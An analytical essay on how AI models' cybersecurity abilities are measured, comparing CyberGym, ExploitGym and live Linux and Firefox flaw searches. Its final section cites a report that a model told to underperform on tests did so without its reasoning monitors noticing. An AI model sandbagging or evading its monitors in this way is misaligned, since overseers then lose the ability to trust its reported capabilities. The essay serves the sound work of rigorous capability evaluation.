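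Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% on the hardest questions to 100% on the easiest. Averaging two runs instead of using one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a test with 14 items, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points either way after one run, and would never fall below about 15 points however many runs were added.

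Repeated runs help more when the aim is to compare two models. Sida Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when comparing two models, because models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points if testers ignore that both models answered the same questions. It falls to about 8 points if they compare the results question by question, and to between 2 and 4 points if they also average many answers to each question.

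Twenty runs of each model might well show whether o1-preview or Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better at triggering these 14 flaws. The runs would cost about $2,900 in total, at the published $105.54 and $41.37 per run. Wang and colleagues estimate that one full run of CyberGym costs about $3,000 without extended reasoning. For nearly the same money, testers could study two models in depth on Nginx or measure one model on 188 projects.

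The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar distinction in *Best Practice* (2026). It advises that more items increase statistical power, while more diverse items support broader conclusions. Adding 50 more planted flaws to Nginx would increase statistical power but do little to support broader conclusions.

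### In defense of small tests

Wang and colleagues argue that small security benchmarks can give unstable results and may miss much of the complexity of real work. The calculations above support the first criticism, but some conclusions don't need a large sample.

One success can prove that a capability exists. As Sida Wang observes, nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. The model o1-preview triggered memory errors in 13 different places in Nginx, in too few attempts for luck to explain it. This shows, without a confidence interval, that a model from 2024 could trigger memory errors in a large, real program when given the right file.

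However, this argument works only once. Wang points out that after the first surprise, a test needs ordinary statistics to support any further conclusion. Also, when a problem is so hard that success would be astonishing, most runs fail and teach the testers little. Wang suggests getting more information from each question. In the Nginx test, for example, testers could record whether a failed input at least reached the flawed code.

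A small set is also easier to check. One person can read the explanations of 14 flaws and confirm that each triggering input works. CyberGym is too large for that, so Ding and Wu relied on a language model for most of their audit. A small set is easier to replace too, so a team could plant 14 new flaws for each generation of models and keep them private until the test is over.

Good test items can also be very expensive to make. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and experienced attorneys labeled at an estimated cost of $2 million. Fourteen carefully made flaws may well be more useful than 1,000 careless ones, as long as nobody ranks models by a difference of three flaws triggered.

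A run of the Nginx test costs far less than a full run of CyberGym, mainly because the Nginx test is short. CyberGym costs about $2 per item, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Nginx run cost about $3 per flaw, so the argument from running costs is weaker than it looks.

A large test can also be shortened. Wang and colleagues offer a random subset of 300 CyberGym items, which should cost about $600 at the same rate. If the items are independent, its margin of error is at most about six percentage points either way. The subset was easily precise enough to show that GPT-5 does better with high reasoning effort than with minimal.

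Careful selection can shrink a test further. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with more than 10,000 questions, from only 100 of them, with an average error of less than two percentage points. The questions were chosen because their results predict the results on many others. This method can fail for a model that specializes in one field, which is a concern for models trained for security work. It also needs a large test to start from, so it could shorten CyberGym but couldn't make the 14 Nginx flaws represent other programs.

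Testers could run about 20 CyberGym items, each from a different project, for the $41 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Nginx run cost. The interval would still be wide, and some of the flaws might be in the model's training data, but the result would apply to far more programs than Nginx alone.

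## Does a high score predict success against real software?

Even a perfectly precise score on thousands of flaws would measure only how well a model does on prepared test items, which someone already knows how to trigger. Most readers of the score care about other abilities. A software developer wants to know whether the model would find the flaws still hidden in a program, and a government may want to know whether it could help someone break in. Triggering a flaw is a step between noticing it and exploiting it, so the score helps these readers only if models that are better at triggering flaws also tend to be better at noticing or exploiting them.

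### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

Wang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 find unknown flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. The models received the code without any description of a flaw, as in level 0 of CyberGym.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score, with a description | 9.4% | 22.0% (300 items) |
| Crashes in current software | 16 | 56 |
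| Distinct zero-days, confirmed by hand | 7 | 22 |
| Zero-days that the other model missed | 3 | 18 |

The two models found 25 different zero-days between them. OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes these projects, so fuzzing had so far missed these flaws, although some may have been in code too new to have been fuzzed much.

GPT-5 did better on both tasks, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". GPT-5's lead in the search is probably real, since a split of 18 to 3 gives a p-value of about 0.0015 on the sign test if the flaws are independent. But a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that the benchmark is a good proxy. Even if CyberGym scores had nothing to do with finding zero-days, the two rankings would agree half the time. With five models, the chance of the rankings matching by luck would be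 one in 120.

The prediction also depended on the model's reasoning setting. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored only 7.7% on CyberGym, lower than GPT-4.1, so anyone relying on that score would have expected GPT-4.1 to find more zero-days.

It is still plausible that a high score predicts success against real software, because both the test and the real work require a model to read unfamiliar code and build an input that the program accepts. The score could stop predicting success if developers trained models for the test. Wang and colleagues also tried three models specialized for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. The models did well on SWE-bench, but none scored above 2.0% on CyberGym. A model trained heavily on reproducing old OSS-Fuzz flaws might do just as badly at finding flaws in a new program.

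Scores are also a poor guide to small differences between strong models, because the ranking can depend on the task. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. The specialized model did better on ExploitGym, which tests the exploitation of known flaws, and on an internal test of finding zero-days in current open-source software. It did worse on another internal test that combines finding flaws with writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns.

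The AI Cyber Challenge provides some evidence from outside CyberGym. DARPA reports that the systems in the final found 18 real, previously unknown flaws (six in C code and 12 in Java) in addition to the planted ones. So systems built to trigger planted flaws can also find real ones. But the total doesn't show whether the teams that did best on the planted flaws also found the most real ones, so it doesn't establish that a score on planted flaws predicts success on real ones.

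### From a fault to a working exploit

ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers the flaw, a description of the flaw and the source code. Of its 898 items, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's V8 engine and 193 from the Linux kernel.

Each target system contains a secret that the model can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. The model proves its success by submitting the secret, which it can't have memorized because a new one is generated each time.

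A model might still get the secret through some other flaw, so a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. One agreed with the experts every time, and the other made two mistakes.

In the main experiment, the models had two hours per item, and the testers switched off standard defenses such as memory address randomization. They later turned the defenses back on and repeated the items on which the models had succeeded.

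| Model | Got the secret | Used the intended flaw | Share of all items | Still succeeded with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |

The official score counts only exploits of the intended flaw, which suits a developer who wants to know how serious a particular bug is. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the first column is more relevant to risk. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are much closer in that column, because 90 of GPT-5.5's successes used flaws other than the intended one.

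The models' ranking also depends on the target. Claude Mythos Preview did better on ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited more of the Linux flaws (22 versus 12). The total would therefore mislead someone responsible for Linux servers.

### High on one test, low on the other

The next table compares the two tests. Most of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym come from CyberGym's collection, so the tests share some vulnerabilities as well as the same kind of code. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports the scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model from OpenAI, and a second set of scores for GPT-5.5.

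| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 13.4% (Wang and colleagues), 25.95% (OpenAI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 39.5% (OpenAI) |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than ten points below Claude Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but exploited about a tenth as many flaws. A high CyberGym score clearly isn't sufficient for exploiting flaws without help, though it may well be necessary, since a model has to trigger a flaw before it can use it.

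ExploitGym's percentages are hard to interpret because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Nobody has a working exploit for every item, so the highest possible score is unknown. Across all their experiments, including some with a six-hour limit, Wang and colleagues got successful exploits for 239 items. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which is 17.5% of all the items but 66% of those 239.

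In November 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026).

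GPT-6 Cyber's score on ExploitGym is not evidence that it is weaker than the models that score above 80% on CyberGym. ExploitGym requires a model to gain forbidden access, while CyberGym requires it to trigger a sanitizer fault, and more than a third of ExploitGym's targets are V8 or the Linux kernel.

Comparing the 48.5% with older ExploitGym scores is also risky. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original experiment and nearly twice as much in OpenAI's. More time, a higher reasoning setting or a looser rule for counting successes could explain the difference. Counting every run in which GPT-5.5 got the secret, by any route, would raise its original score to 23.4%.

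OpenAI has also changed its own setup. By August 2026 it was running ExploitGym in what it calls a "new internal implementation", where GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% comes from that setup, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored even lower there, more than seven points below its 39.5% in June. The published scores of the three security models are 39.5%, 32.1% and 48.5%, so a reader comparing them might wrongly conclude that the second model was worse than the first.

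### When a test is nearly solved

CyberGym scores rose quickly. In 2025, the best result Wang and colleagues reported was 22.0%, for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and the best without it was 17.9%, for Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, and some developers have since claimed more than 90%. Part of this rise came from better scaffolds and larger budgets, which is how Anthropic raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by seven points without changing the model.

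Scores this high no longer rank the best models reliably. Neowin reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a lead of 1.8 points, or about 27 items. If each model had been tested on its own random set of 1,507 flaws, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, so a lead this size could easily be luck. Comparing the models' results item by item might show whether the lead is real on these items, but the audit of CyberGym found grading errors that affect more than 27 items.

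Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are 1.3 points apart on CyberGym, but Claude Mythos Preview succeeded more than twice as often in ExploitGym with the defenses on. These results are consistent with Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which concluded that nearly saturated tests hid its lead over GPT-5.5.

A nearly solved test is useful for checking that a model has basic skills. If a new model scores 40% on CyberGym, either it is far behind the best models or something is wrong with the setup, and the testers should find out which before they run anything more expensive. The test can also still show differences between smaller models. A government might care more about when a model that anyone can download first reaches 80% than about whether the best model scores 90% or 95%.

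Testers can also replace the items with newer ones. The software company noze reports in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The post treats the gap as a measure of how inflated the first score is. That could be right, since the model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Unlike the original, the rebuilt test leaves room for better models to score higher.

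### Searching without a description

CyberGym-E2E covers more of a developer's work in securing a program than a test that supplies a description of the flaw and ends once an input triggers it. The model gets only the code and the tools to build and run it, and must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code.

Shi and colleagues grade the result in four steps. The input must crash the original program, the model's patch must stop that crash, and the project's own tests must still pass. Finally, they run the original triggering input from OSS-Fuzz on the repaired program. If that input no longer causes a crash, the model gets credit for the intended flaw. A model that repairs a different flaw passes the first three steps, and they count this as a valid success.

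The newer models worked on 920 flaws from 139 projects, with limits of 90 minutes and $10 per flaw. The researchers removed the spending limit for the last row.

| Model | Triggered some flaw | Repaired it and passed the tests | Repaired the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

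Once the models had triggered a flaw, they nearly always wrote a patch that passed. In a separate version of the test, the three models received the triggering input and the crash report at the start, and each repaired between 83% and 87% of the flaws. Finding and triggering a flaw is therefore the main difficulty. However, some of the patches only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in the code.

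About two thirds of GPT-5.4's successful repairs were of flaws other than the intended one. Counting them addresses the objection that a test with fixed targets gives no credit for other genuine flaws, but it also makes the higher percentages easy to misread. The programs are old versions, and developers have since fixed many of their flaws, so a model that finds a flaw in 66% of them won't find a new one in 66% of current programs. In the search through current software, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days in 431 projects. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.4, so the difference isn't only due to the software, but that search is closer to what a developer would experience today.

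The spending limit of $10 per flaw also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 costs more per word than its rivals, so it often reached the limit while it still had approaches to try, and it came last. Without a limit, it repaired more of the intended flaws than either rival had for $10. The lower score is relevant to someone with $10 to spend per flaw, and the higher one to someone worried about a well-funded attacker.

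### Reports from live software

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated system that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, builds exploits to confirm them and writes patches.

In a single run, the system confirmed 948 Linux kernel flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer, and it wrote a patch for each. Linux's maintainers still have to review the patches before they can protect users. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). GPT-5.5's run on ExploitGym works out at about $260 per successful exploit. Much of the difference is probably the cost of finding the flaws, because ExploitGym supplies the flaw and an input that triggers it.

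In the same run, the model could not always turn a flaw it had triggered into a working exploit. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%.

Searching real software for unreported flaws avoids several weaknesses of a prepared test. Nobody tells the model where to look, and it can't have memorized the answer to a flaw that nobody had reported. The software's maintainers can also judge how much a flaw matters, which a sanitizer can't do even when it confirms that a program misused its memory. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity.

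Live targets also let a model combine flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that used four vulnerabilities together. A test that gives credit only for the one flaw assigned to each item can't measure this ability, which may matter a great deal in a real attack.

The main thing missing from these reports is the total number of such flaws in the Linux kernel. Nobody knows that total, so 948 could be most of them or a small fraction. The Linux result therefore can't be converted to a percentage and compared with a CyberGym score, where a model that triggered 948 of the 1,507 flaws would score 63%.

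Two searches of the same software can give a rough estimate. Biologists use this method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. In the search through 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days, and GPT-5 found four of those seven. If GPT-5 finds about four sevenths of all the flaws within reach of such models, its 22 zero-days imply a total of

22 × 7 / 4 = 38.5.

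The two models found 25 flaws between them, so about 13 would remain to be found. That estimate is probably too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both models tend to find the easy ones. It is also very imprecise, because only four flaws were found by both models. The same calculation would be much more precise for Linux if OpenAI published how many flaws two of its models had both found there.

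Few reports on live software compare models, and the comparisons can mislead. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 Linux flaws, less than a fifth of GPT-6 Cyber's total with the same surrounding software. Refusals may explain some of the gap. On an internal set of advanced security requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% even with reduced safeguards, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. If the version used on Linux refused at a similar rate, the count of 166 would greatly understate its ability to exploit flaws.

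Comparisons between companies are harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI choose different programs, spend different amounts and publish the findings they consider most impressive. Once maintainers patch a flaw that one model found, later models can't find it, so the second company to search a program has a harder task. In a fixed test, the flaws stay in place for every model.

CyberGym scores and searches of real software are therefore most useful together. If several models searched the same version of the same programs with equal budgets, testers could check whether the scores predict how many flaws each model finds. They would have to keep the findings private until every model had finished, which would delay repairs, so the test would be responsible only if the search were short.

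### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can trigger a flaw. Failing a test doesn't rule out that ability, because the test tries only a few of the possible prompts, scaffolds, time limits and numbers of attempts.

Many failures in ExploitGym had causes other than a lack of ability. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided that the flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the items. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of the runs before the model had used a single tool, and none of the remaining runs made progress toward an exploit. A tester who saw only the final score might have concluded that the model couldn't exploit flaws, though it had exploited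 120 of them without the filters.

Extra time helps some models more than others. With six hours per item, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the original two-hour limit. The two-hour scores therefore understate what Claude Mythos Preview can do much more than what Claude Opus 4.6 can do. If a model's successes level off despite extra time, that is better evidence that it has reached its maximum ability than a low score alone, although a different scaffold might still produce more successes.

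In CyberGym-E2E, with no spending limit, Claude Opus 4.5 had repaired a flaw in 13.9% of the tasks after 30 minutes, 23.2% after 60 and 34.1% after 90. The last half hour added more than the one before it, although Shi and colleagues write that extra time brings diminishing returns. The score was still rising when the test ended, so 34.1% is a lower bound on what the model could do with more time.

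A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the model was instructed to underperform in some tests, it could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its reasoning. Testers therefore can't rule out deliberate failure just by reading a model's reasoning and finding nothing suspicious, though the result doesn't show that the model hides its abilities when nobody asks it to.

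Before testers count a success, they have to rule out that the model remembered the answer or triggered the wrong flaw. Even a genuine success applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that triggers a flaw through a harness, when given the right file, may not be able to reach the same flaw through a running server. Success can also depend on the defenses in place. In ExploitGym, standard defenses stopped 112 of Claude Mythos Preview's 157 exploits.

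A risk assessment should especially avoid underestimating the model. In August 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below "Critical", the top level of its scale for dangerous capabilities. A rating like that depends on what the model failed to do, so testers should first give the model every reasonable advantage. They can remove its refusals, supply the hints an expert attacker would have, try several scaffolds and keep going until extra time and attempts stop helping. If the model still fails, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the capability. It is weaker evidence about what the same model could do a year later, when people will have built better tools around it.
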